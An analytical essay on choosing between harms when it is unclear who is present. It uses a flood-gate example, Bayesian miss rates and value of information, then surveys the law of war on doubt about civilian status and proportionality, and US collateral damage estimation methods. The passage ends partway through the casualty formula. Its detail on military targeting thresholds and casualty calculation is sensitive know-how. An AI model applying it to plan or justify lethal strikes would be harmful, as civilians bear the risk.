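# Weighing harm to people when it is uncertain who is present: targeting doctrine and AI agents

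## Choosing between harms when it is unclear who is there

People and machines often have to choose between actions that could hurt someone without knowing who is present. An air force planning a strike may have an hour of drone video and an old database entry for the building. A self-driving car has a few frames of camera and radar data, and a software agent that manages computer systems may have only a file of records about the people who depend on them. Comparing the options by the harm they would do requires a civilian estimate, the number of civilians the decision-maker believes an action would harm. This estimate is nearly always uncertain, and the choice can depend on whether the comparison accounts for that uncertainty. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, supplies most of the tools for handling it.

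An example with invented figures shows how they work. A river is about to flood a town, and a controller can save the town only by opening a gate that floods either district A or district B. Spotters have confirmed three people in B. Most residents of A have left, but based on past evacuations, the controller estimates a 0.4 chance that one group of eight stayed behind. A drone camera passes over A and shows nobody. In this simplified example, the water harms everyone in the district it reaches.

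The quickest way to decide is to use a single-figure estimate, a best guess that the controller treats as the truth. The camera shows nobody in A, so the controller estimates zero people there and floods A because zero is less than three.

### What a blank image is worth

That reasoning leaves out the camera's miss rate, the share of people present whom a sensor or method fails to report. In a thousand floods like this one, the group would be in A in 400. If the miss rate is 0.3 and the camera finds either all eight people or none of them, it would show nothing in 120 of those 400. It would also show nothing in the other 600, when the district is empty. The group is therefore present in 120 of the 720 cases with a blank image, so a blank image lowers the chance that the group is there from 0.4 to 0.17. Expected harm is the number of people harmed in each possible situation, weighted by the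 probability of that situation. For A it is about 1.3 people, not zero. Flooding A is still the better choice on average.

With a miss rate of 0.9, the camera shows nothing in 360 of the 400 floods where the group is present. After a blank image, the chance that the group is there is therefore 360 out of 960, or 0.375. Expected harm in A is then 3.0 people, the same as in B.

This counting is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a prior chance p and a miss rate m, the chance that the group is there after a blank image is:

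m × p / (m × p + 1 − p)

This form of the formula assumes that the camera never reports people in an empty district and that it detects either all eight people or none. If the camera instead missed each person independently with probability 0.9, it would miss all eight only 43% of the time, and expected harm after a blank image would be 1.8 people instead of 3.0. The all-or-nothing assumption is more accurate when the eight are under one roof, because the same roof hides them all. The calculation therefore depends on whether a quoted miss rate refers to groups or to individuals. In an experiment with African elephants, *Testing the Accuracy of Aerial Surveys for Large Mammals* estimated that observers in aircraft missed 24% of herds but only 13% of individual animals, because larger herds are easier to spot.

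A miss rate of 0.9 has some support from field data. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026), a company-funded study of drones that search for missing people, tested a standard detector on images of mountain locations that were not in its training data. The detector found 45% to 53% of the people, depending on how many false alarms were allowed. In the study's own footage, shot from 60 metres and higher, a still person in ordinary clothing was among the detector's 16 strongest candidates in at most 7.5% of samples. At 90 metres, the same person in a bright vest was among them in up to 100%. The field sample is small (one site, two afternoons) and does not separate the effect of clothing from those of height, pose and cover. Still, it suggests that one camera can have very different miss rates for different people. In the flood example, a miss rate of 0.5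 gives an expected harm in A of 2.0 people, while a miss rate of 0.925 gives 3.05, which changes the choice to B.

Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for a miss rate measured in the field. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) ran a detector over drone imagery from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023. Venkat and Anjali report that the detector had found 84% of the people in a public test set. In the search imagery, it missed members of the search team and marked rocks and tree limbs as people.

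The assumed miss rate can also be wrong for a reason nobody has measured. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, and ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders but heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later worked out how much weight to give that silence. They put the chance of hearing a working beacon within range at 0.9, and the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92; if they could only survive or fail together, it was 0.72. A weighted average gave 0.77, and so a miss rate of 0.23. Their map consisted of 75,000 possible wreck sites. As in the smaller flood calculation, they multiplied the probability of each site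 that had been within range of a ship by 0.23, then rescaled the whole map so that it summed to one.

The wreck lay inside the area the ships had covered. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a charged battery, it gave no signal, so the true miss rate had probably been close to 1. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons and had drawn a second map assuming both had failed, and the wreck was in a high-probability part of that map. The *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that a single joint distribution covering working and broken beacons would have been better than two maps.

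The flood controller can treat a doubtful camera that way. Suppose the camera is equally likely to be good (miss rate 0.3) or bad (miss rate 0.9). Bad cameras produce more blank images, so a blank image raises the chance that this one is bad from 0.5 to 0.57. The expected harm in A, across both possibilities, is 2.3 people.

These probabilities are not much use unless they are calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches how often the statement proves true. Testers check this by sorting a system's reports into bins by stated probability. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) gives the example of a bin for every detection with a stated probability between 80% and 90%. If the system is calibrated, between 80% and 90% of those objects exist. But calibration doesn't ensure that the probabilities distinguish one district from another.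 A controller who never looked at a camera and gave 0.4 for every district would be perfectly calibrated if groups stayed behind in 40% of them.

### Carrying the uncertainty forward

A controller may compare actions using the whole range of possible facts and their probabilities, rather than a single estimate. Whether it can do so depends partly on what the sensor software passes on. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) notes that a perception algorithm may compute a probability distribution over possible states of the world or only a single estimate. With a single estimate, the user has to work out the uncertainty from other knowledge, such as test results.

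Ignoring the uncertainty leads to more expected harm as the number of people who might be present grows. If the possible group is twenty people instead of eight and the miss rate stays at 0.9, the most likely number of people in A is still zero, because the chance that the group is there is below one half. A controller who acts on that best guess floods A, with an expected harm of 7.5 people, while one who accounts for the uncertainty floods B and harms three. The best guess would still be zero if the possible group were two hundred people. Repeated choices add a selection effect, because options chosen for their low estimated harm tend to do more harm than estimated.

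Some experimental evidence suggests that agents behave better when they have information about where their perception is unreliable. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) trained simulated driving agents to cover 150 metres of straight road quickly without a collision, and hid some of the other vehicles from them. Agents with no warning of this learned to drive defensively. Agents that received a signal showing which vehicles might be missing adapted to the situation and generally finished faster while still accounting for the risk. The signal was exact, which no real sensor can guarantee. The unwarned agents' blanket caution is one possible default action, meaning what a system does when it is too unsure to choose on the merits.

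### What a second look is worth

In the tied case, either choice has an expected harm of 3.0 people. Suppose the controller can first send a scout into A who will certainly find out whether the group is there. With probability 0.375 the group is present, and the controller floods B and harms three people. With probability 0.625 A is empty, and flooding it harms nobody. Expected harm before the scout leaves is therefore 0.375 × 3, or 1.125 people. The difference of 1.875 people is the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the decision from looking again before acting. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) traces the formal study of this idea to David Blackwell's work in the 1950s on comparing experiments.

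| Miss rate (illustrative) | Chance the group is in A | Expected harm of flooding A | Least expected harm without a second look | Expected harm with a perfect second look | Value of the look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.375 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.125 | 1.875 |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The look is worth most at the tie, where the controller has the least reason to prefer either district.

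Real second looks are imperfect, and *Beyond expected values* (2023), on environmental decisions, points out that they can achieve at most the value of perfect information. If a thermal sensor with a miss rate of 0.3 makes the second pass, and its errors are independent of the camera's, the look is worth 1.3 people. A second pass by the original camera, again with independent errors, is worth only 0.19, and nothing if the group is in a cellar. Wildlife researchers distinguish perception bias, when observers miss an animal that is in view, from availability bias, when the animal is under water and nobody could have seen it. *Refining estimates of availability bias to improve assessments of the conservation status* credits these terms to Marsh and Sinclair. Repeating the same kind of look helps only with perception bias.

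Looking also takes time. If the delay puts an extra two people in the town at risk, on average, it outweighs the information, which is worth 1.875 people. *Rationalising data collection for supporting decision making in building energy systems* (2024) likewise subtracts the cost of information from its value, and ties that value to epistemic uncertainty, which is ignorance that more data would reduce. Uncertainty about whether the group is in A is of this kind. More data would not reduce uncertainty that comes from chance variation. If each person in the water has an even chance of reaching high ground, the controller cannot learn from more reconnaissance who will make it. That uncertainty belongs in the calculation of expected harm but gives no reason to wait.

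An observation can make a decision worse if the decision-maker misinterprets it. In Xu's example, a driver is behind a truck in the next lane. The truck brakes, which usually means that a vehicle hidden in front of it is cutting in. A driver who sees the braking but infers nothing about the hidden vehicle takes it as an opening to change lanes, and does worse on average than one who did not see the braking and stayed in lane. The same can happen in the flood example. With no camera, expected harm is 3.2 people in A and 3.0 in B, so the controller floods B. If the controller has a camera with a miss rate of 0.95 and treats every blank image as an empty district, expected harm rises to 3.1.

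### When the average is enough

If every additional person harmed counts the same as the last and there is no chance to look again, the options can be compared by expected harm alone. Flooding A and flooding B are then equally bad, because each has an expected harm of three people. But flooding B harms three people for certain, while flooding A harms nobody with probability 0.625 and eight people with probability 0.375.

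That difference matters under a cutoff. A rule against any action with more than a one-in-ten chance of harming five or more people would rule out flooding A even with the good camera, when A's expected harm is less than half of B's. The difference also matters if harm counts more than proportionally as the number of people harmed rises. If a loss counts as the square of the number harmed, B scores 9 and A, with the good camera, scores 0.167 × 64, or 10.7. A controller who cared most about the chance of harming nobody would instead flood A, even in the tie. The value of waiting, as above, also depends on the distribution, because information has value only if some possible finding would change the choice.

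An average can also hide how badly the unluckiest people fare. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) consider choices in which one option has a somewhat higher expected value for every person but a much worse outcome for those who end up worst off. They argue against the principle that one should always choose that option.

### Presence, number and status

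"Who is there" covers at least three uncertainties: whether anyone is present, how many people there are, and what status they have. A sensor reading can be correct about one and wrong about another. Aerial surveys of animals have measured errors of all three kinds. *Errors in aerial survey count data* (Davis, Silverman and colleagues, 2022) analysed surveys of waterbirds over the Gulf of Mexico in which two observers looked out of the same side of the plane. For 36% of records, only one observer had noted anything. In an online test with photographs of 200 to 1,000 birds, counts ran from 40% to 150% of the true number, and experienced observers did no better than novices. In about 14% of the survey records, the two observers named species from different families, although some of those pairs may have been different birds. Of the 102 papers on survey methods that the study reviewed, 78 dealt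 with missed animals, 27 with counting errors and 10 with misidentification.

*Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving* (2020) also distinguishes "uncertainty in existence" from uncertainty about where a known object is or what it will do next. Uncertainty in existence covers both objects beyond the field of view and phantom detections.

In the flood example, doubt about status might mean a one-in-five chance that the eight people, if present, are a rescue crew with boats who would come to no harm. Expected harm in the tied case is then 0.375 × 8 × 0.8, or 2.4 people, and flooding A becomes the better choice. In war, the law has its own rules on doubt about status. Doubt about number also applies to B, because the example treats three as exact when a confirmed count is only a minimum. A controller who allowed for missed people only in A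 would be too inclined to flood B.

### Whether to add up harms at all

We have assumed so far that the controller should choose by results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines a view as consequentialist if it makes normative properties, such as the rightness of an act, depend only on consequences. Minimising expected harm is one such view, and others differ on which consequences count. Suppose the controller floods A when the chance of the group being there is 0.17, and eight people drown. If rightness depends on actual consequences, flooding A was wrong, though the controller may be blameless. If it depends on expected consequences, flooding A was right. If it depends on foreseeable consequences, a controller who never asked for the miss rate cannot use the blank image as a defence.

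Critics of consequentialism often reply with a case called Transplant, in which a surgeon could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Killing the patient results in less total harm, but most people find it abominable. Some consequentialists accept this conclusion, while others change how they add up the harm, for instance by counting a killing as worse than a death. If applied consistently, the objection would apply first to opening the gate at all, and only then to the choice of district.

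John Taurek's 1977 essay "Should the Numbers Count?" rejects adding up harms to different people. Taurek would not call the deaths of five people worse than the death of one other person without an explanation of "to whom or for whom" it was worse. Each of the five loses one life, as the one does, and nobody suffers five deaths. Defenders of such views often appeal to the separateness of persons. *Don't Count on Taurek* describes this as the idea that adding up harms across people fails to respect their distinctness and treats them as mere objects.

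Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, sets out an awkward logical consequence of Taurek's position. For Taurek, saving Aaron is as good as saving Betty, and saving Betty is as good as saving both Aaron and Alex. Yet saving both Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, because it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. "At least as good as" is therefore not transitive, as it would have to be if a single number measured the goodness of each outcome. Muñoz thinks Taurek cannot avoid this consequence but can accept it, provided that value has a separate dimension for each person.

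A controller who agreed with Taurek would ignore the size of the group in A, but would still need the camera and its miss rate to judge whether anyone is there. If A is empty, flooding it is better for the three people in B and worse for nobody.

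## What the law of war says about uncertain civilian harm

An attacker in war, like the flood controller, is often unsure who is present. International humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that restrict how armed forces fight, treats doubt about status differently from doubt about numbers. The main treaty text on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never joined it, but Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer on the war that began between those three states in February 2026, says the Protocol's core targeting provisions generally reflect customary law, which binds every state.

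The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian when that person's status is in doubt. Its only guidance for doubt about how many civilians are present is that attackers must weigh the "expected" harm, and lawyers disagree about how likely harm must be before an attacker has to count it.

### Doubt about status

Attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning fighters and objects that contribute to military action. Everyone outside the armed forces and organised armed groups is a civilian and loses protection only while taking a direct part in the fighting. The facts are often ambiguous. A drone crew may see someone digging beside a road without knowing whether the hole is for a bomb.

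Under Article 50(1), an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) has a similar rule for objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. If it is doubtful whether the enemy is using one for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Together these articles make up the doubt rule, which sets a default action for an attacker who cannot settle the question.

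Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) point out in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the rule would contradict long-standing state practice if any doubt barred an attack. The British military manual applies the rule only in cases of "substantial doubt", and adds that it does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare (2009) sets the threshold at the level of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold back. US forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. A 2013 US policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty", but a government can tighten or relax such a policy without changing the law.

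The legal scholar Geoffrey Corn has proposed that the evidence required for an attack should depend on the kind of target. He borrows the standards that US courts apply to police searches and similar intrusions. Reasonable suspicion would be enough for enemy soldiers and equipment, while an object that normally serves civilians would require probable cause. For a civilian who seems to have joined the fighting, the attacker would need a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than false.

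### Doubt about numbers

Once a target qualifies as military, the proportionality rule limits the harm an attacker may do to nearby civilians. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack that "may be expected to cause" civilian deaths, injuries or damage "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The conference that drafted the Protocol chose "expected to cause" over "create a risk of", but its rapporteur could not explain how the two differed in substance.

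Courts judge the attacker's expectation by the information available before the attack. The usual test comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. In 2003 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers call this person the reasonable commander. An attack on a building that turns out to be full of civilians does not break the proportionality rule if the commander had no reason to suspect they were there, but it may well break the rule if the commander left a report about them unread.

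Outsiders rarely know what information an attacker had. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.

The Galić test also does not specify how probable harm must be to count as expected. Suppose a planner wants to bomb a weapons store and estimates a 10% chance that 60 people are sheltering in its basement. The bomb will kill all of them if they are there, and no civilians if they are not.

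The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about uncertain civilian harm. The majority held that an attacker counts harm in full if it is reasonably expected and ignores it if it is merely speculative. A minority held that the less likely the harm, the less military advantage an attacker needs to justify the attack. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare defines "expected" as "more likely than not", in the commander's good-faith assessment.

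| Reading of "expected" | Treatment of uncertain harm | Deaths counted at a 10% chance (illustrative) | Deaths counted at a 60% chance (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn majority | Count in full if expected, ignore if speculative | 0 or 60 | 60 |
| Tallinn minority | Multiply by the probability | 6 | 36 |
| Harvard manual | Count if more likely than not | 0 | 60 |

Under the majority's view, how a planner weighs a 10% chance of civilian harm depends on whether the planner regards that harm as expected or speculative. The Tallinn experts agreed only that an expectation does not require certainty and that a "mere possibility" is not enough.

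None of these readings protects civilians best in every case. Suppose the store would justify at most 20 civilian deaths (the law sets no such figure). A planner who multiplies the possible deaths by their probability may attack if the chance that the basement is occupied is no more than one in three, while one who follows the Harvard manual may attack if it is no more than one in two. If the store would justify 40 deaths, the limit under multiplication rises to two in three, and the Harvard manual's limit of one in two becomes the stricter one.

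The "more likely than not" test also gives different results depending on whether the planner applies it to each person or to the total. Suppose that each of ten residents has a 0.4 chance of being at home, independently of the others. A planner who considers them one at a time counts zero, because each is more likely to be out. But there is a 62% chance that at least four are at home, so a planner who considers the total counts four. Similarly, strikes on ten stores like the one in the example would kill 60 people on average, but a planner who follows the Harvard reading would count zero for each strike.

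Schmitt and Schauss side with the Tallinn minority. On their account, an attack breaks the proportionality rule when:

the sum of V(civ) × P(harm) is excessive relative to V(effect) × P(effect)

V(civ) is the value of each civilian or civilian object at risk, and P(harm) is the probability that the attack harms them. V(effect) is the value of what the attacker hopes to achieve. P(effect) is the product of the chance that the attacker has identified the target correctly, the chance that the weapon kills or damages it, and the strength of the link between that damage and the wider aim. For a strike on an insurgent leader, there might be a 0.8 chance that he is in the building, a 0.9 chance that the strike kills him, and a value of 0.5 for the link between his death and the disruption of his group, which makes P(effect) 0.36. A planner who reduced the 60 people in the basement to six, but counted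 the military advantage in full, would bias the comparison towards attacking.

They argue for discounting harm by its probability because counting unlikely harm in full would rule out too many attacks, while ignoring it below some threshold would disregard a real risk to civilians. They add that commanders already consider probability. Prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal similarly argued, in the case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, that the weight of civilian harm depends on how likely it is.

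They also warn against using the formula mechanically. They call it a "cognitive framework", since nobody can put exact values on civilian lives or military effects. Like the Harvard experts, they consider harm excessive only when it significantly outweighs the advantage. Because the formula relies on an average, it can't distinguish a 10% chance of 60 deaths from the certain death of six people.

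### The duty to find out

Article 57 adds duties that apply even when an attack would satisfy the proportionality rule. Planners must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The steps taken to verify a target and reduce harm are called feasible precautions.

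The duty to verify requires an attacker to seek information. Schmitt and Schauss read it as continuing after the attacker has enough evidence to attack, for as long as any doubt beyond speculation remains. The duties to consider other weapons, tactics and targets also begin as soon as civilian harm is more than speculative. A planner who counts zero deaths in the basement under the Harvard reading must therefore still consider a smaller bomb, or an hour when the basement is more likely to be empty. Article 57 also requires planners to verify that the Protocol does not otherwise prohibit the attack. Since the proportionality rule is part of the Protocol, the duty plausibly extends to finding out how many people are in the basement.

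A 1980 weapons treaty defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", given the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. Britain and France adopted this definition when they ratified the Protocol. A 1956 Red Cross draft had called for "all possible precautions", but in 1972 several government experts objected that absolute duties would be unworkable in war. According to the Dutch military manual, what an attacker can do depends on the freedom to choose weapons and methods, and on the intelligence and time available.

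The time available for checks differs most between planned and "dynamic" targeting. According to Just Security, planned attacks usually take shape hours or days ahead, which leaves time for extensive intelligence work and legal review. In dynamic targeting, forces respond to a threat or opportunity that may soon disappear. The legal standard is the same in both cases, but fewer checks are practicable in ten minutes than in two days. A crew that finds a rocket launcher about to fire may have time only to study the live video and check a no-strike list.

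Lack of time is a much weaker excuse when the target is a fixed building that has been on a target list for years. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis of the US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, argues that feasibility requires target data to be at least reasonably current. Warnings are also easier to give when the target cannot move and the defender cannot threaten the attacker, because surprise then matters less.

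Schmitt and Schauss propose that a precaution is infeasible only when its expected military disadvantage is excessive relative to the expected civilian harm. They reject the view that any added risk to the attacker's troops makes a precaution infeasible. Their formula counts all the civilian harm at risk, but their example of a smaller bomb depends on how much harm the precaution would avoid. The harm avoided is the better measure for a search, and it equals the value of information. In the basement example, an average of six lives is at risk. An informant who knows whether the basement is occupied could save all six if the planner would call off the attack on learning that it was occupied.

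### The US presumption of civilian status

The US Department of Defense publishes a *Law of War Manual* as legal guidance for its forces. The first edition (2015) stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists", and the 2016 text kept this position. However, the same passage prohibited attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

The department reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note on the revision, describes how much discretion they keep. There is no fixed standard of proof, and commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided that they act in good faith, take feasible precautions to verify the target, and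 meet their other duties to reduce civilian harm. The new text does rule out some inferences, such as that a man is a target merely because he is of military age.

The revision also lists examples of feasible precautions, including checking no-strike lists, gathering more information about the target, and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals. Commanders can also issue an order or warning and see how people react, as when a warship tells a vessel to stop. The department added that the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

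Some military lawyers objected to the new presumption. Nasu and Watts (2023), in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, argue that it is broader than the Protocol's, which applies only in cases of doubt. Under the revised text, soldiers seem to start by assuming that everything around them is civilian. Nasu and Watts also criticise the word "presumption". The Protocol's drafters replaced "presumed" with "considered" in the article on persons, to avoid confusion with a separate presumption about prisoners of war. Nasu and Watts infer that the drafters wanted something less formal than a legal presumption. In a commentary cited by Schmitt and Schauss, three participants in the conference found no difference in meaning between the two words.

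The first objection is weaker against the revised text, which gives commanders discretion. A commander acting in good faith can overcome the presumption without any fixed amount of evidence and with some doubt remaining, so it is not very demanding. It mainly requires the attacker to treat a target as civilian unless there is a reason to think it is military.

The 2023 text still appears to be in force in late 2026, although the evidence is indirect. In March 2026, Orenstein cited the revised section as current authority for presuming that schools are civilian. As of late November, the most recent articles in Just Security's *Law of War Manual* collection did not report a new edition. The institutions that apply the text have changed more visibly. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026) criticised Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for weakening military posts and mechanisms meant to ensure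 compliance with the laws of war.

### Does a presumption reward hiding?

The old Manual's main practical argument was that fighters have more reason to look like civilians if they know their enemy must treat people whose status is in doubt as civilians. The Manual therefore warned that presuming such people to be civilians would probably "increase the risk of harm to the civilian population".

A small game with invented figures can test this. A defender has ten fighters near a village of 30 civilians and knows what rule the attacker must follow. The defender decides whether the fighters camp apart from the village or hide in it, and the attacker then applies the rule.

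If the fighters camp apart from the village, the attacker can identify them and will kill eight. If they hide in the village, they look like everyone else, so each of the 40 people there has a 0.25 chance of being a fighter. Hiding also means giving up heavy weapons and large formations, which the defender considers as bad as losing three fighters.

Under a loose rule, the attacker may shoot anyone with at least a 0.2 chance of being a fighter. If the fighters hid among civilians, the attacker would kill eight of them and 24 civilians. Hiding would be as bad for the defender as losing 11 fighters, so the fighters camp apart from civilians. Under a presumption of civilian status, the attacker needs evidence specific to each person. Suppose that surveillance eventually exposes four of the hidden fighters and that each of the four attacks kills one bystander. Hiding is now only as bad for the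 defender as losing seven fighters, so the fighters hide.

| Attacker's rule (illustrative) | Defender's loss if fighters camp apart | Defender's loss if they hide | Defender's choice | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 8 | 11 | Camp apart | 0 |
| Presumption | 8 | 7 | Hide | 4 |

The old Manual is right in this version of the game, because the presumption changes the defender's behaviour and four civilians die as a result.

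This result depends on the defender being willing to camp away from civilians. Some defenders might hide among civilians under either rule, because they have nowhere else to go or because civilian deaths help them recruit. Against these defenders, 24 civilians die under the loose rule and four under the presumption. If the attacker does not know which kind of defender it faces, the presumption saves civilian lives on average when the chance that the defender would hide anyway is more than one in six. The chance may often be higher than that. Schmitt and Schauss describe armed groups that are too weak for conventional fighting and have learned that blending in with civilians makes them harder to target.

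The loose rule also permits more attacks than the 2016 text did, though that text already prohibited attacks on speculative grounds. If the 2016 text in effect required a 0.3 chance that someone was a fighter, hidden fighters whose apparent chance was 0.25 were already protected from attack without individual evidence. They would therefore have hidden even without the presumption. A stricter rule gives fighters a new reason to hide only if hiding lowers their apparent chance of being fighters below the new threshold but not below the old one. Fighters also benefit from hiding among bystanders under the proportionality rule, with or without a presumption, because expected harm to bystanders counts against an attack even on a confirmed fighter.

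Another objection is that a presumption adds no value, given what the law already requires, and only burdens US forces. Colonel Ted Richard holds this view, and Charles Dunlap endorses it in Lawfire's *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023). The objection is hard to reconcile with the incentive argument, because if a presumption does not change whom soldiers may attack, fighters gain nothing from it by hiding. A presumption could still burden soldiers by making them hesitate, but then it would change some attacks.

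### How sure a soldier must be before killing

The game compares rules by how many civilians die under each. A separate moral question is how sure a soldier must be, for each killing, that the person is a lawful target. The legal scholar Adil Haque, whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, thinks there is a minimum level of certainty that no military advantage can lower. In his view, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and it must be strong enough to justify forming a belief at all.

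Above this minimum, Haque lets the required certainty depend on the danger of holding fire. In one of his examples, a soldier sees three armed men. If they pose no immediate threat, the soldier may attack only when reasonably convinced that they are insurgents, which is Haque's highest standard. If they seem about to attack a similar number of soldiers or civilians, the soldier needs to be reasonably confident of this. If they seem about to attack a much larger number, a reasonable belief is enough. Haque sets a high standard because he holds that killing is worse than letting die, so mistakenly shooting an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous person who may go on to kill.

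The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Sparing Civilians* (2015) that, other things being equal, killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was that the person was innocent. On this view, a soldier does a greater wrong by shooting someone who was almost certainly harmless than by shooting someone who looked very much like a fighter, even if both victims turn out to be innocent.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque imports ideas from outside the law. They prefer to apply the law's own balance between military necessity and humanity to doubt about status as well. On their view, an attack is lawful if the value of the desired effect, multiplied by its probability, exceeds the harm from a mistake, multiplied by its probability. They therefore accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable.

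An invented case shows where the two views differ. A soldier sees a man who, if he is a fighter, will kill four people tomorrow unless the soldier shoots him. The shot would certainly kill the man. Let p be the probability that he is a fighter. If every life has equal value, the formula permits the shot when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.2. The soldier could therefore shoot a man who was 75% likely to be a civilian. Haque would forbid this because the evidence suggests that the man is a civilian. If killing a fighter would bring a benefit worth only a quarter of a life, the formula would require p to be above 0.8, and the two views would be much closer.

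High-value targets are a problem for the formula. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attack on a very valuable target may be justified despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification", though they do not intend anyone to use the formula to calculate the answer. But Article 50(1) protects people whose status is in doubt, and it is difficult to see how that could exclude a man who is probably a civilian.

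Haque's minimum also has a drawback, since a spared fighter may go on to kill civilians. One compromise is to keep the formula but give extra weight to mistaken killings. If a mistaken killing counts as twice as bad as a death the soldier fails to prevent, p must be above one in three before the soldier may shoot. If it counts as four times as bad, p must be above one half. But if the man would kill 40 people instead of four, the soldier may shoot whenever p is above one in eleven, even with the fourfold weight. With any fixed weight, the required p falls below one half when enough lives are at stake, so someone who thinks soldiers should never shoot a person who is probably a civilian needs a separate minimum like Haque's.

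## How the United States estimates civilian harm, and how the estimates turned out

The proportionality rule depends on how much civilian harm an attacker expects, and the US military has a standard method for estimating that harm. Before a planned strike, a trained analyst forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian objects in a collateral damage estimate. The method comes from CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers.

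Two old editions of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* are public. The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the 2009 edition, and the Pentagon later released the 2015 edition. The Pentagon restricts access to the current edition, 3160.01E, from July 2024. Its details may differ, but the outline seems to be the same. According to the Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026), new analysts spend five days learning a method with the same five levels as the old editions, and must score at least 80% on each of two exams. Military schools in Canada, France, Australia and the Netherlands use the same course material.

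### The five levels

The analyst first draws a hazard area around the target. Its size depends on the collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the weapon's effects with the likely error in its delivery. If no civilian building or other protected object lies inside the area, the estimate is "low" and the analysis usually ends. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level of analysis, where tighter restrictions on the weapon may shrink the area.

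| Level | What the analyst considers | When the estimate is "low" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The target, its surroundings and special hazards such as chemical plumes | No protected object lies where a person in the open would have a 10% or greater chance of a serious wound |
| 2 | Precision-guided weapons in general | Same test as Level 1 |
| 3 | A particular weapon and fuse | Same test as Level 1 |
| 4 | The construction of nearby buildings, usually with a bomb that explodes underground or inside the target | No nearby building has a 1% or greater chance of structural damage from the blast |
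| 5 | The number of civilian casualties | The casualty estimate is no higher than a set cutoff |

A strike with a "low" estimate can still harm people. Suppose 20 people are standing in a park just outside the hazard area, and each has a 9% chance of a serious wound (an illustrative figure). The strike would seriously wound 1.8 of them on average, but the Level 1 estimate would still be "low".

At Level 4, the Joint Chiefs of Staff also assume that civilians near the target are indoors, where walls give them some protection from fragments, because nobody can accurately predict how passers-by will move. Analysts must still account for foreseeable crowds, such as rush-hour traffic or spectators at a football match.

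### From floor space to a casualty figure

Only Level 5 produces a number of people. For each building or outdoor area that the weapon would affect, the analyst calculates:

casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The population density comes from a table that lists day, night and special-event figures for each type of place, including village houses, apartment blocks, schools, hospitals and stadiums. Regional commands are responsible for the figures in their areas, and the table is blank in the released edition. The casualty factor is either 1.0, for outdoor areas and buildings that reach into the inner half of the collateral effects radius, or 0.25, for buildings that reach only into the outer half.

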